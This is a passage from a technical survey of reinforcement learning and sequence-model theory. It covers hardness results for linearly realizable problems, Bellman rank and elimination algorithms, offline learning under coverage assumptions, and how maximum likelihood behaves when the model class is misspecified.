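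Before the last step, the outcomes of ordinary actions do not depend on k. The learner can therefore find k only by guessing it or by reaching the last step, where the rewards depend on k. With 6,000 features, the construction allows about 1.1 billion actions, so guessing is impractical. Each ordinary action ends the game with probability at least 1/2, so with a horizon of 31 the chance of reaching the last step is at most one in a billion.

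With a simulator, the learner can ask about the last step directly, and the gap lets it recognize the best action once its estimates are accurate enough. Wang and colleagues summarize the four cases, where "polynomial" means polynomial in d, H and the inverse of the gap:

| | Simulator | Interaction only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Q*, no guaranteed gap | Exponential | Exponential |
| Linear Q*, constant gap | Polynomial | Exponential |

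Both constructions use a number of actions exponential in d, but hardness does not depend on having that many. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) gives a lower bound for problems with few actions.

### Going back, and knowing every policy's value

If there is a gap, the learner needs much less than a full simulator. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting*, let the learner return to states it already visited in the same episode, like a player reloading a saved game. Their algorithm uses a known gap to decide when to go back, and the number of samples it needs is polynomial in d, H and the inverse of the gap.

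The construction of Wang and colleagues shows why it helps to return to an earlier state. Each ordinary action continues the episode with probability at least 1/6, so a learner that can return to its last state after a failure needs at most six attempts per step on average, or 180 to get through 30 steps. There it can try 6,000 actions with linearly independent features, and their final rewards determine v(k). A learner that cannot go back would need about a billion episodes to reach the last step once.

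Another approach is to assume that the Q-functions of all policies are linear, not only Q*. Weisz and colleagues report that a learner with a simulator then needs a number of queries polynomial in d and H. The learner can avoid regression on its own estimates by following a policy to the end of the episode and recording the total reward, which is an unbiased sample of the policy's Q-function. Each regression is well specified because that Q-function is linear. The learner then switches to the greedy policy for the fitted function, and that policy's Q-function is also linear. If the Q-functions are only within ε of linear, the method guarantees a policy within order √d·ε of the best, ignoring the horizon. The same factor √d appears in misspecified linear bandits.

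### Bellman rank

Neither of these routes covers a learner that can only interact with its environment and uses a nonlinear class, such as a set of neural networks. Assuming a low Bellman rank does cover this case, because it limits how many essentially different situations the learner can meet. Jiang and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017, and Foster and Rakhlin use a later version of the definition.

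The Bellman residual of a candidate Q at a given step is the average of

Q(s, a) − r − max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

over the states and actions that a policy visits at that step. Q* has zero residual under every policy. A wrong candidate may have zero residual under one policy and a large one under another. Imagine a table with a row for every policy, a column for every candidate and the residual in each cell. The Bellman rank is the rank of this table, or the largest such rank if the steps differ. If it is d, every row is a combination of some d rows, so a candidate that passes the test under those d policies passes it under all of them.

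An algorithm called BiLinUCB uses this property through elimination, much as a learner crosses off classifiers that mislabel an example:

1. From the candidates that remain, take the one that predicts the highest total reward, and run its greedy policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Estimate the residual of every candidate under that policy, and delete those whose residuals so far are too large.

The total reward that a candidate predicts for its own greedy policy exceeds the actual reward by the sum of its residuals under that policy. With high probability, Q* is never deleted, so the highest prediction is at least the optimal value. The candidate with the highest prediction therefore either has a nearly optimal greedy policy or has a large residual at some step, which can be detected from the batch. The rank limits how often the second case can occur. If the class contains Q*, the algorithm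 finds a policy within ε of the best after about H⁴d² ln|F|/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where |F| is the number of candidates.

BiLinUCB does not need completeness, because it tests only whether residuals average to zero and never fits a function to a backup. Foster and Rakhlin obtain regret of order T^(2/3) without completeness by running BiLinUCB first and then committing to its policy. A variant that assumes completeness improves this to √T.

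The game with a billion endings has an enormous Bellman rank. At the last step, the candidate for ending i wrongly predicts a reward there, and a policy that leads to another unrewarded ending cannot expose the mistake. The table for that step has rank 2^30 − 1. Many other problems have a small rank:

- If there are S states and A actions, the rank is at most SA.
- In a low-rank Markov decision process with d features, and a class of linear functions, it is at most d.
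- If both Q* and the optimal state values V* are linear in known d-dimensional features, it is at most 2d for a suitable class, although a linear Q* alone is not enough.
- If the frequency with which each policy visits each state and action is linear in d features, it is at most d for any class. The learner does not need to know these features.

A related version of the definition covers environments where the learner sees rich observations, such as images, that come from a few hidden states. The rank is then at most the number of hidden states, if each observation can come from only one of them.

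Jin and colleagues generalize Bellman rank by combining it with the eluder dimension, which measures how many times in a row a learner in a bandit problem can meet an action whose reward it couldn't predict from the earlier ones. Their Bellman eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of distributions over states and actions in which, for each distribution, some candidate's residuals average to nearly zero under every earlier distribution but not under that one. It is small for every problem with a low Bellman rank and for some without, such as those with generalized linear functions. The elimination algorithm OLIVE solves these problems when the class contains Q*. Jin and colleagues' own algorithm, GOLF, needs fewer samples but assumes completeness. Foster and Rakhlin caution that no single known condition captures every learnable problem.

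### Can a computer find the policy?

The elimination algorithms use data efficiently but require a lot of computation, because they have to search all the remaining candidates for the most optimistic one. In linear problems this search is a difficult non-convex optimization.

Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, study an assumption that lies in strength between a linear Q* and linear Q-functions for all policies. The learner is given a set Π of policies whose Q-functions are all linear in d known features, and must come within ε of the best policy in Π. When Π consists of greedy policies, each of which picks the action with the highest linear score, this is NP-hard for ε up to 0.05, even with a simulator. For softmax policies, which choose actions at random but favour those with higher scores, they show that no randomized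 algorithm can run in time substantially below exponential in d^(1/3), assuming that no randomized algorithm can solve the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time.

If the Q-functions of all policies are linear, efficient algorithms exist for learners with a simulator. Their policy-improvement argument fails when only the policies in Π are assumed to have linear Q-functions, because the scores that define Π may use different features from those that represent the values. The greedy policy for a fitted Q-function may then lie outside Π, so its own Q-function may not be linear.

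Linear Bellman completeness, where the backup of every linear function is linear, makes learning possible with a polynomial number of samples, but the general algorithms that achieve this are computationally intractable. The usual efficient method, adding an exploration bonus to the estimated values, fails because completeness covers only linear functions. The bonuses are not linear, so the backup of an estimate that includes one may lie outside the class. Low-rank processes avoid this problem because the backup of every function is linear.

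Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, give an algorithm for problems in which the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action, while rewards and the starting state may be random. Its running time and sample size are polynomial in d, H and 1/ε. It needs no external subroutine when the set of actions is finite, but for a very large set it needs one that finds the action with the highest linear score in a given state.

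The algorithm works through the steps in order and collects a small set of policies whose average feature vectors span those of all other policies, with bounded coefficients. Data from these policies are enough to estimate values in every relevant direction. The algorithm also estimates the parameters of the immediate rewards, which turns the task into planning with known rewards. This avoids an assumption in earlier work that the parameters of the Q-functions are bounded. For random transitions, Golowich and Moitra found an algorithm in 2024 that is efficient for a small, constant number of actions, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with that number. Mhammedi and colleagues described the general case as open in July 2026.

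## Can a fixed dataset with good coverage make up for a weaker assumption?

The problems in the previous section were hard mainly because the learner could not reach the informative states. If the learner starts with data from all of those states, a class that contains Q* might be enough. Offline reinforcement learning studies this situation. The learner receives logged transitions (state, action, reward, next state) and must return a policy without trying any actions itself. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials and online education as examples, because experiments there affect real people and accurate simulators are hard to build.

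### Measuring coverage

Let μ(s, a) be the probability that a logged transition starts with action a in state s. Concentrability with coefficient C means that, for every s and a, no policy has a probability above C·μ(s, a) of being in state s and taking action a at any given step. If some policy has a 10% chance of being in a particular state and taking a particular action at some step, and that pair makes up 1% of the data, then C is at least 10.

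Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that concentrability is enough if the class is also Bellman complete, so that the backup of every function in the class stays in the class. Repeated regression on the learner's own estimates then needs on the order of

C ln(|F|/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

transitions, where γ is the discount factor and ε is the tolerated loss as a fraction of the largest possible total reward. The number of states does not matter. As in the previous section, a candidate's error in predicting a policy's total reward comes from its Bellman residuals on the states and actions that the policy visits. Regression makes the squared residual small on the data, and on the policy's own states it can be at most C times larger. The same density-ratio argument applies to covariate shift in regression.

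Concentrability also restricts the environment. In the game with 30 steps and 2^30 endings, some policy reaches each ending with certainty, so μ must give each ending a probability of at least 1/C. These probabilities sum to at most 1, so C is at least 2^30 for any dataset. Chen and Jiang prove that in such games no learner succeeds with a reasonable number of samples, even if it can choose μ. But if a few hidden states generate all the observations, some μ has a C no larger than the number of hidden states times the number of actions.

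A learner with whole trajectories could avoid value functions by reweighting the logged rewards, as bandit learners do when they evaluate policies. But if the logged policy chose between two actions at random, only one trajectory in 2^30 on average matches a fixed plan of 30 steps. This problem, which Jiang and Xie call the "curse of horizon", occurs even if the environment has a single state, where a modest dataset contains all the necessary information.

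### The 2019 conjecture

Chen and Jiang conjectured that concentrability is not enough when the class is only assumed to contain Q*. Their formal statement was about learners whose only information about each state is the values the candidate functions assign to it.

When transitions are random, the candidate that best satisfies the Bellman equation on the data can be wrong. Suppose a state gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. Q* assigns the first state 0.5, which always differs from the value of the observed next state by 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.25. A wrong candidate that assigns 0.5 to all three states has zero error on these transitions. If the class is complete, the learner can estimate the noise by fitting the targets within the class, and then subtract it from the average squared error.

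Chen and Jiang also showed that a class M of models is enough if it contains the true environment, with a sample size proportional to C ln|M|. The learner can use the models to construct both the candidate value functions and all the backups it needs. Proving the conjecture therefore required a family of environments so large that even ln|M| is huge, while only a few value functions describe all of them.

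### A tournament between value functions

Xie and Jiang (2021), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, found a method that needs only Q* in the class, though it requires stronger coverage. It compares two candidates f and f′ at a time:

1. Round the values of both functions, and group together all state–action pairs on which f has the same rounded value and f′ does too.
2. Regress the targets computed from f onto the functions that are constant on each group.
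3. Measure how far f is from the result.

If f or f′ is Q*, the functions that are constant on the groups include Q* up to rounding. Such classes cannot cause the divergence in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, because fitting them amounts to an exact backup in a simplified process where each group behaves like the average of its members. That backup shrinks errors, and its only fixed point is Q*. So Q* passes every comparison, while a candidate far from Q* fails its comparison with Q*. Other comparisons can have either result without harm. The learner returns the greedy policy of the candidate whose worst comparison result is best.

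Comparing pairs keeps the number of groups small. With ten rounded values, a pair of functions creates at most 100 groups, whereas grouping by 20 functions at once could create 10^20. The method needs on the order of

C² ln(|F|/δ)/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸)

transitions, up to logarithms. If the class only comes within ε_F of Q* everywhere, the loss can grow by (4 + 8√C)ε_F/(1 − γ)², which is 3,600ε_F for C = 16 and γ = 0.9. A class of a million functions would also require about a trillion comparisons, so the method is more practical for choosing among a few value functions that other algorithms have produced.

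Here C measures something stricter than concentrability. Every action must be reasonably common in every state of the data. The probability of moving to any next state s′ must also be at most a constant times the frequency of s′ in the data, for every starting state and action, even in states that no policy reaches. The analysis requires this condition because errors spread through the simplified process, which may visit states that the real one does not. Xie and Jiang give a small example where the method fails under ordinary concentrability.

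### A class of two functions that is still too hard

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture for all learners, whether or not they can identify individual states. For any number of states S of at least 9, they construct problems with two actions, a concentrability coefficient of at most 16 and a class of two functions that contains the Q-function of every policy. Any learner with fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) transitions loses a constant fraction of the largest possible reward on at least one of these problems.

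A version without discounting shows how this works. From the start state, one action leads to an ending W that pays 3/8. The other leads to a random member of a hidden "planted" subset of N intermediate states. Each planted state leads either to X, which pays 1, or to Y, which pays 0. The remaining intermediate states, which no policy can reach, lead to Z or Y. The problem takes one of two forms:

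| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted share of the intermediate states | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Payment at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every intermediate state | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The learner should choose W in World 1 and the other action in World 2. Only the first choice matters, so all policies have the same Q-function, and one function per world is enough. The planted subset does not affect the values, since planted and unplanted states have the same value.

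The data cover the start state, all intermediate states equally, and W, X and Y. They omit Z, which is allowed because no policy can reach it. In both worlds, 1/8 of the transitions from intermediate states lead to X, 3/8 to Z and 1/2 to Y, so the learner cannot tell the worlds apart from these frequencies. It could do so by seeing the same intermediate state more than once, for example when one transition enters a state and another leaves it. With a million intermediate states, though, a dataset of 200 transitions has only about a 1% chance of containing such a repeat. A learner that cannot distinguish the worlds must lose at least 1/16 on average in one of them.

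Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage. If the data included only the intermediate states that a policy can reach, a quarter of those states would lead to X in World 1 and half in World 2, and a few dozen transitions would usually be enough to tell the worlds apart. The data from unreachable states hide this difference. Xie and Jiang's coverage condition rules out the example. Unplanted states lead to Z, so the data would have to include Z, where a single reward identifies the world.

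Bellman completeness would also rule it out, but only with a very large function class. In World 1, the backup of World 2's value function is 1/4 on planted states and 3/4 on the others, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible planted subset. The logarithm of its size would grow in proportion to N.

### Data from real policies

No policy could have produced the data in this example. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for data that mix the state–action distributions of real policies at particular steps. All states are now reachable, but the data over-represent states that are rare at the step that matters. The number of samples must be at least of order

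min{S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ))}.

This bound is weaker than the first when coverage is good, since 2^(C/32) reaches a million only when C is 640. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also object that the construction depends on hiding every step of an episode after the first two.

Whole trajectories would solve the example with two worlds. Each logged episode with the second action passes through a planted state and records where that state leads, so the learner can directly estimate the chance of reaching X. Separate transitions lose this link between consecutive steps.

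Jia and colleagues prove that trajectories are not enough in general. They study policy evaluation, where the learner must estimate a given policy's total reward and the class contains that policy's Q-function. The required sample size can grow exponentially with the horizon H, even with two actions, complete trajectories from a single logged policy, and a concentrability coefficient of order H³.

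Their explanation generalizes over-coverage. If every function in the class assigns equal values to two states, and the data rarely contain the same state twice, the learner can do no better than treat them as one. Merging all such states gives a new process, in which each group's transitions are the average of its members' transitions in the data. The policy may visit some groups far more often in the merged process than in the original. Concentrability computed in the merged process determines how many samples policy evaluation needs in the worst case, and it can be exponential in H even when the ordinary coefficient is small. Xie and Jiang's condition keeps it bounded.

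A fixed dataset with good coverage can be enough under a stronger assumption about the class. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, assume that the Q-functions of all policies are linear in d known features. They show that if the data satisfy concentrability and consist of whole trajectories, a learner can find a nearly optimal policy from a number of trajectories polynomial in d, H, C and 1/ε.

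Linear Q-functions don't guarantee completeness. Suppose both actions in a state have value 1 under every policy, but one gives a reward of 1 immediately while the other gives 0.5 now and 0.5 later. If the two actions have identical features, a linear function can represent their equal values but not their different immediate rewards. This problem arises only in states where the choice of action hardly matters, so the learner skips those states, adding up the logged rewards until the trajectory reaches a state where the choice does matter. With those states skipped, the backup of every function is linear. The method needs trajectories because it must follow the logged path through the skipped states.

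Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025, revised 2026), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, reduce the requirement to C³H⁷d³/ε² trajectories, up to logarithms. They also show that a learner that knows the policy that produced the data can evaluate any given policy from C⁵H⁷d³/ε² trajectories. These bounds are polynomial but very large. With C = 16 and H = d = 10, the first is about 4 × 10¹³/ε². Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan know of no computationally efficient way to run the policy-optimization method.

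### When the data cover only the best policy

Concentrability requires the data to cover every policy, but real datasets often record only a few. Partial coverage requires only that the data cover the states and actions of an optimal policy. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) use a class of four functions to prove that learning can fail under partial coverage even if the class contains Q* and is Bellman complete.

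In their construction, the learner first chooses between actions u and v. One of them pays 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in a large group A. The other pays 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in an equally anonymous group B. Every state in A leads to a state s_A, and every state in B leads to s_B. Three final actions are available there:

- In s_B, action z pays 1.
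- In s_A, action z pays 0, while one of the actions x and y pays 1 and the other −2.

The logged policy chooses u and v equally often, then always chooses z. The best plan is to choose the action that leads to group B and then choose z, and the data cover this plan with a ratio of at most 2.

The states in both groups have the same optimal value, 1, because the best action in s_A also gives a reward of 1. The learner therefore cannot tell from Q* which group a state belongs to, and the four functions differ only in which of u and v is better and which of x and y gives a reward of 1. If the learner could play perfectly in s_A, choosing the wrong first action would lose only Δ. But x and y never appear in the data, and a blind choice between them gives −0.5 on average, so the learner's safest choice is z, which gives 0. Choosing the wrong first action therefore loses about 1, even though Δ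 is tiny.

The learner can identify the right first action from the rewards, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² transitions. Alternatively, it can wait until the same group state appears in both a transition from the start and a transition to s_A or s_B, which takes on the order of √S. To come within ε of the best reward, any learner needs at least on the order of

(1/ε)·min{√S, 1/Δ²}

transitions. With Δ = 0.01 and a hundred million states, both terms in the minimum are 10,000, and a smaller Δ with more states pushes the requirement up without limit. If the learner has whole trajectories, the minimum also includes 2^H, and the bound shrinks by a factor polynomial in H, so trajectories do not rescue it over long horizons.

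### Estimating values and making a decision

Completeness helps the learner in this problem discard wrong value functions, but it is still difficult to choose a policy that is safe for all the functions that remain. Liu and colleagues therefore bound the learner's loss by the sum of two terms. The first, the estimation error, measures how badly the remaining candidates can violate the Bellman equation on the states that the optimal policy visits. The second, the decision complexity, measures how much a carefully chosen policy can still lose in the environments compatible with those candidates.

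The usual cautious rule takes the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted reward and follows its greedy policy. Suppose one candidate assigns 1 to action x and 0 to action y, and the other assigns 0.49 to x and 0.51 to y. The second candidate predicts a lower reward for its best action, so the rule chooses y and loses 1 if the first candidate is true. Choosing x loses at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues' algorithm instead looks for the policy, possibly random, with the smallest worst-case loss over the compatible environments. It gives less weight to an environment if the data cover its optimal policy poorly.

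Three conditions keep the decision complexity small:

- The best action beats every other action by a fixed gap in each state. The gap need not be known in advance.
- The objective includes a penalty for leaving a reference policy. The learner then needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, where an earlier analysis required 1/ε⁴.
- With continuous actions and linear values, the reward falls off steeply enough as the action moves away from the best one.

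The estimation error is small if the class is complete, or if a second class contains the true density ratio, as the next subsection explains. Low Bellman rank also keeps the error small, but only if each record contains two independent transitions from the same randomly drawn policy and the coverage condition applies to feature vectors of policies instead of states. Liu and colleagues show that dropping either requirement makes learning from a polynomial number of samples impossible. Any condition on the decision side can be combined with any on the estimation side, which gives nine learnable settings, seven of them new.

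### Assuming that a second class contains the density ratio

The density ratio w*(s, a) compares how often the optimal policy visits a state and action with how often they occur in the data. Density-ratio realizability assumes that a class W of bounded functions contains w*. For each candidate f and each w in W, the learner averages

w(s, a)·(f(s, a) − r − max over a′ of f(s′, a′))

over the data, and keeps only the candidates for which every such average is close to zero. Q* passes because its expected residual is zero at every state and action, whatever the weights. For any other candidate, the weight w* turns the average over the data into the average over the optimal policy's own visits, up to a constant factor. Like BiLinUCB, this test averages residuals without squaring them, so the learner doesn't need completeness.

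Assuming that W contains the ratio can be as demanding as the assumption it replaces. In the example with two worlds, the ratio for the policy that takes the second action is positive on planted states and zero on the other intermediate states, so W needs a different function for each possible planted subset. With a million intermediate states, half of them planted, ln|W| is about 693,000. The sample bound is proportional to ln|W|, so it again grows with the number of states. Foster and colleagues note that such a class may be prohibitively large without prior knowledge of the environment. Under partial coverage, the ratio controls only the estimation error, so the learner still needs a gap, a penalty or a steep enough reward to make a safe decision.

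## What happens when a sequence model cannot represent its source?

A learner with logged data can try to imitate whoever produced the data instead of looking for the best policy. It then has to learn a probability distribution over whole sequences of actions. A language model learns the same kind of distribution from text, and the standard method in both cases is maximum likelihood.

Let P be the source's distribution over sequences of H tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model Q in a class Π gives a probability to every possible next token after any earlier ones. The probability of a whole sequence u is the product

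Q(u) = Q(u₁) · Q(u₂ | u₁) · … · Q(u_H | u₁, …, u_(H−1)).

Maximum likelihood selects the model that gives the training sequences the highest probability. The log of that probability is a sum of next-token log-probabilities, so this is ERM with the log loss on next-token predictions. Developers pre-train language models this way. Roboticists call the same procedure behaviour cloning, with the state in place of the earlier tokens and the expert's action in place of the next token.

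### A guarantee that ignores sequence length

The squared Hellinger distance compares two distributions over whole sequences. For each sequence, take the square roots of its two probabilities and square their difference, then add up the results:

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(u) − √Q(u))² = 2 − 2 Σ √(P(u)Q(u)).

The squared distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if no sequence has positive probability under both. If each sequence gets a score between 0 and 1, for example for whether a proof is correct, the average scores under P and Q differ by at most D. The last sum is the affinity, and for independent tokens the affinity of the whole sequence is the product of the affinities of its tokens. For a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time, the squared distance is 0.010 for one flip and 0.80 for 100 flips.

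If Π contains the source, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that maximum likelihood on n sequences returns a model Q̂ with

D²(P, Q̂) ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million models, 10,000 sequences and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0037, whether each sequence has ten tokens or a million.

The proof resembles the elimination argument for classifiers. Maximum likelihood can return a wrong model Q only if Q gives the sample at least as high a probability as P does. The average of √(Q(u)/P(u)) over sequences from P is at most the affinity, 1 − D²/2, and over n independent sequences these averages multiply. By Markov's inequality, the probability that Q's likelihood is at least P's is therefore at most (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). A union bound over Π gives the result. Each sequence counts as one example, so the bound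 has no explicit dependence on H. It can still depend on H through ln|Π|, which grows in proportion to H if every position has its own parameters.

For a deterministic expert and a total reward of at most R, the same approach bounds the imitator's loss by 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n. An older analysis had an extra factor of H because it measured the average rate of mistakes per step and then assumed that one early mistake could ruin all later steps.

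Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on episodes of different lengths H. When H ranged from 50 to 500 in a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, the loss relative to the expert did not grow, and in BeamRider it fell slightly. The loss rose slightly with H in a driving task, and more clearly when a small GPT-2 network learned to close brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the task itself, since the product of the expert network's weight norms, a rough measure of complexity, also grew with H. Every imitator had the same architecture as its expert, so the class contained the source by design. The experiments therefore test the theorem only when its assumption holds.

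### The nearest model in KL divergence

If Π lacks the source, no member need match P on the sample, and the proof breaks down. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(u) ln(P(u)/Q(u)).

The expected log loss of a model Q equals its KL divergence from the source plus a term that does not depend on Q. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood therefore converges to the member of the model class Π with the smallest KL divergence from the source, if that member is unique.

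That member can be poor by other measures, because KL divergence has no upper limit. *Rates of convergence of rho-estimators for sets of densities satisfying shape constraints* (2015) illustrates the sensitivity of maximum likelihood with uniform distributions. Suppose the class contains the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to θ for every θ. The source draws 99.9% of its values evenly between 0 and 1 and the rest between 9 and 10. The member with θ = 1 has a squared Hellinger distance of only 0.001 from the source. But it gives values above 9 zero probability, so a single such value rules it out. As the sample grows, the maximum likelihood estimate of θ approaches 10, where the squared distance is about 1.35.

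### Does Bayesian updating avoid the problem?

A Bayesian learner keeps every model instead of selecting one. It gives each model a prior weight and multiplies that weight by the probability the model gives to the data. That probability is the same likelihood, so the weights favour the same models. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that under suitable conditions on the class and the prior, the posterior concentrates near the members with the smallest KL divergence from the source.

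If several members of the class tie for closest to the source, the posterior may never settle. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gives an example in which it does not converge to any limiting distribution. This can happen with a fair coin if the class contains only coins with a 40% and a 60% chance of heads. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes the posterior odds around e^40 in favour of one of the two coins. As the flips continue, the learner keeps switching between near certainty about one wrong coin and near certainty about the other.

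The posterior can be too narrow even when it concentrates on a useful value. Suppose a model assumes that measurements have a variance of 1 when the real variance is 4. The posterior still concentrates on the true mean, but its 95% interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the true mean only about 67% of the time. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) describes a common correction, which raises the likelihood to a power called the learning rate. In this example, a learning rate of 1/4 gives the interval the right width, but when a model has several parameters, a single rate generally can't correct the intervals for all of them.

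In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found a worse failure in ordinary regression. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew x uniformly between −1 and 1 and set y to pure noise. On tails, they set both x and y to 0. The learner averaged over polynomials of increasing degree, all assuming that the noise has the same variance at every x. The simplest model, a constant, contained the true regression function y = 0 and was the nearest to the source in KL divergence.

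Yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to ever higher degrees and predicted poorly. With 100 points and degrees up to 50, it visibly overfitted. It did well when the researchers removed the points at (0, 0), although those points lie exactly on the true curve. The overfitting occurs because a mixture of models can have a lower log loss than any single member. Many curves that agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere can together imitate noise that vanishes at 0, which no constant-variance model can do alone. The mixture then predicts well under log loss but poorly under squared error.

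The concentration theorems do not cover this case because they require stronger conditions than those that suffice for a correct model. Grünwald and van Ommen propose choosing the learning rate by how well the posterior predicts each point from the earlier ones. This gave a rate of about 0.4 here and restored good predictions. Choosing the rate by Bayesian methods did not help enough. In a related experiment with one large but finite model, the ordinary posterior recovered, but it needed far more data than a correct model would.

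### A rare context that spoils the common one

In sequence models, the gap between KL and Hellinger can grow with length. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one parameter θ between 0 and 1. Each sequence of H binary tokens follows either a rare context, with probability 1/H, or a common one. In the common context, the source's tokens are independent fair coin flips, and in the rare one they are all 1s. The model gives each token a probability σ(θ/√H) of being 1 in the common context and σ(θ) in the rare one, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

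With θ = 0 the model is exactly right in the common context. In the rare context no value of θ comes close, since even θ = 1 gives each token only a 73% chance of being 1. For H = 1,000 the two extremes compare as follows:

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 1 in the common context (true value 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.508 |
| Chance of a 1 in the rare context (true value 1) | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| Probability of the all-1 sequence in the rare context | about 10^(−301) | about 10^(−136) |
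| KL divergence from the source | 0.693 | 0.438 |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the source | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Maximum likelihood gives θ = 1. As θ rises, the log loss from the rare context falls at a rate of at least 0.269, while the loss from the common context rises at a rate of at most 0.25, so the total falls until θ = 1. The rare context has this much influence because its log loss adds up over 1,000 tokens, which cancels its probability of 1/1,000. At θ = 0, for example, it contributes 1,000 × ln 2 × 1/1,000, or 0.693, to the total. Its contribution to the squared Hellinger distance, by contrast, is at most 2/1,000.

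This fit brings no practical benefit, because a sequence with probability 10^(−136) will still never appear. The common sequences, however, contain 508 ones on average instead of 500, a shift of half a standard deviation. The error is about 32 times that of the best member. For longer sequences, the error of the maximum-likelihood choice stays at about 0.06 while the best member's error shrinks as 2/H, so the ratio is about 3,100 at H = 100,000.

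More data makes this failure more likely. A sample of 100 sequences misses the rare context 90% of the time, and the fit stays close to 0. If the rare context appears even once, the fit jumps to 1. A sample of 10,000 sequences contains about ten rare ones on average, enough to move the fit most or all of the way to 1.

### How much of this can a learner avoid?

When error is measured by D², maximum likelihood has an approximation factor proportional to H in the example. Even with unlimited data, its error is the best member's error multiplied by this factor.

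Without limits on computation, a constant factor is possible. Baraud and Birgé (2016), in *Rho-estimators revisited*, develop the theory of ρ-estimators, which compare models in pairs using a bounded score. For a candidate Q and a rival Q′, the score of a sequence u is

(√Q′(u) − √Q(u)) / (√Q′(u) + √Q(u)).

The score always lies between −1 and 1, and it is positive if the rival gives u the higher probability. The method averages the score over the sample and returns the candidate whose highest average against any rival is lowest. When θ = 0 is compared with θ = 1 in the example, the rare context adds at most 0.001 to the average, however badly θ = 0 fits it. The common context contributes about −0.031, so the average clearly favors θ = 0.

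Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) apply this method to sequence models and imitation learning in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They obtain a constant factor and, up to constants, the same ln(|Π|/δ)/n error as when the class contains the source. But the method is impractical for large classes because it has to search over pairs of models and its score does not split into a sum over tokens.

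The same researchers show that the log loss has a factor of order H·ln W/δ, where W is the largest ratio of the source's probability for a next token to a model's. If some model gives a possible token zero probability, the factor can be infinite. The 1/δ comes from unlucky samples in which a rare sequence appears too often. A learner can remove the 1/δ by fitting several models on separate parts of the data and choosing among them with a ρ-estimator, which takes little computation when there are few models.

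The factor H is harder to remove. Rohatgi and colleagues consider any learner that fixes its predictions one position at a time, using only the source's behaviour up to that position. This includes every method that minimizes a sum of separate losses for each position, if positions share no parameters. For some source and class, such a learner's error is at least order H times that of the best member of the class, even with unlimited data. But the best member's error in their construction is only 2^(−H), so the learner's amplified error is also tiny. The theorem therefore rules out a better general guarantee but doesn't show that these learners make large errors.

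In an autoregressive linear model, the probability of each next token is proportional to e^(θ·φ), where φ is a vector of known features of the context and the tokens so far, and θ is a parameter vector shared by every position. Maximum likelihood is easy to compute for these models. But if parities with noise are as hard to learn as cryptographers assume, no efficient algorithm can achieve an approximation factor that grows more slowly than every power of H. This holds even for algorithms that may output a model outside the class. For binary tokens, a method that learns blocks of K tokens at a time achieves a factor of order H/K, but its running time grows exponentially with K.

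This left open whether an efficient learner could achieve a factor such as √H. Jiang and colleagues show that one can when tokens are binary and parameters are bounded. Their learner returns a member of the class, runs in polynomial time, and has a factor of order min{d, √H}, where d is the number of parameters. It follows the gradient of the log loss but gives less weight to sequences with extreme gradients.

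The square root comes from balancing two errors. Let α be the amount by which a sequence's probability under the source exceeds twice its probability under the best member, summed over the sequences where it does. If the learner discounts extreme sequences too much, it loses information that it needs to improve θ, so it adds back a fraction τ of the ordinary gradient. The excess α then causes an error of order α/τ through the reweighted gradient and τHα through the ordinary one. The sum is smallest at τ = 1/√H, where both are √H·α. If some member gives every sequence at least half the probability that the source does, α is zero and the factor is constant. In the rare-context example, d is 1, so the learner's error is of order 1/H plus a term that vanishes with more data.

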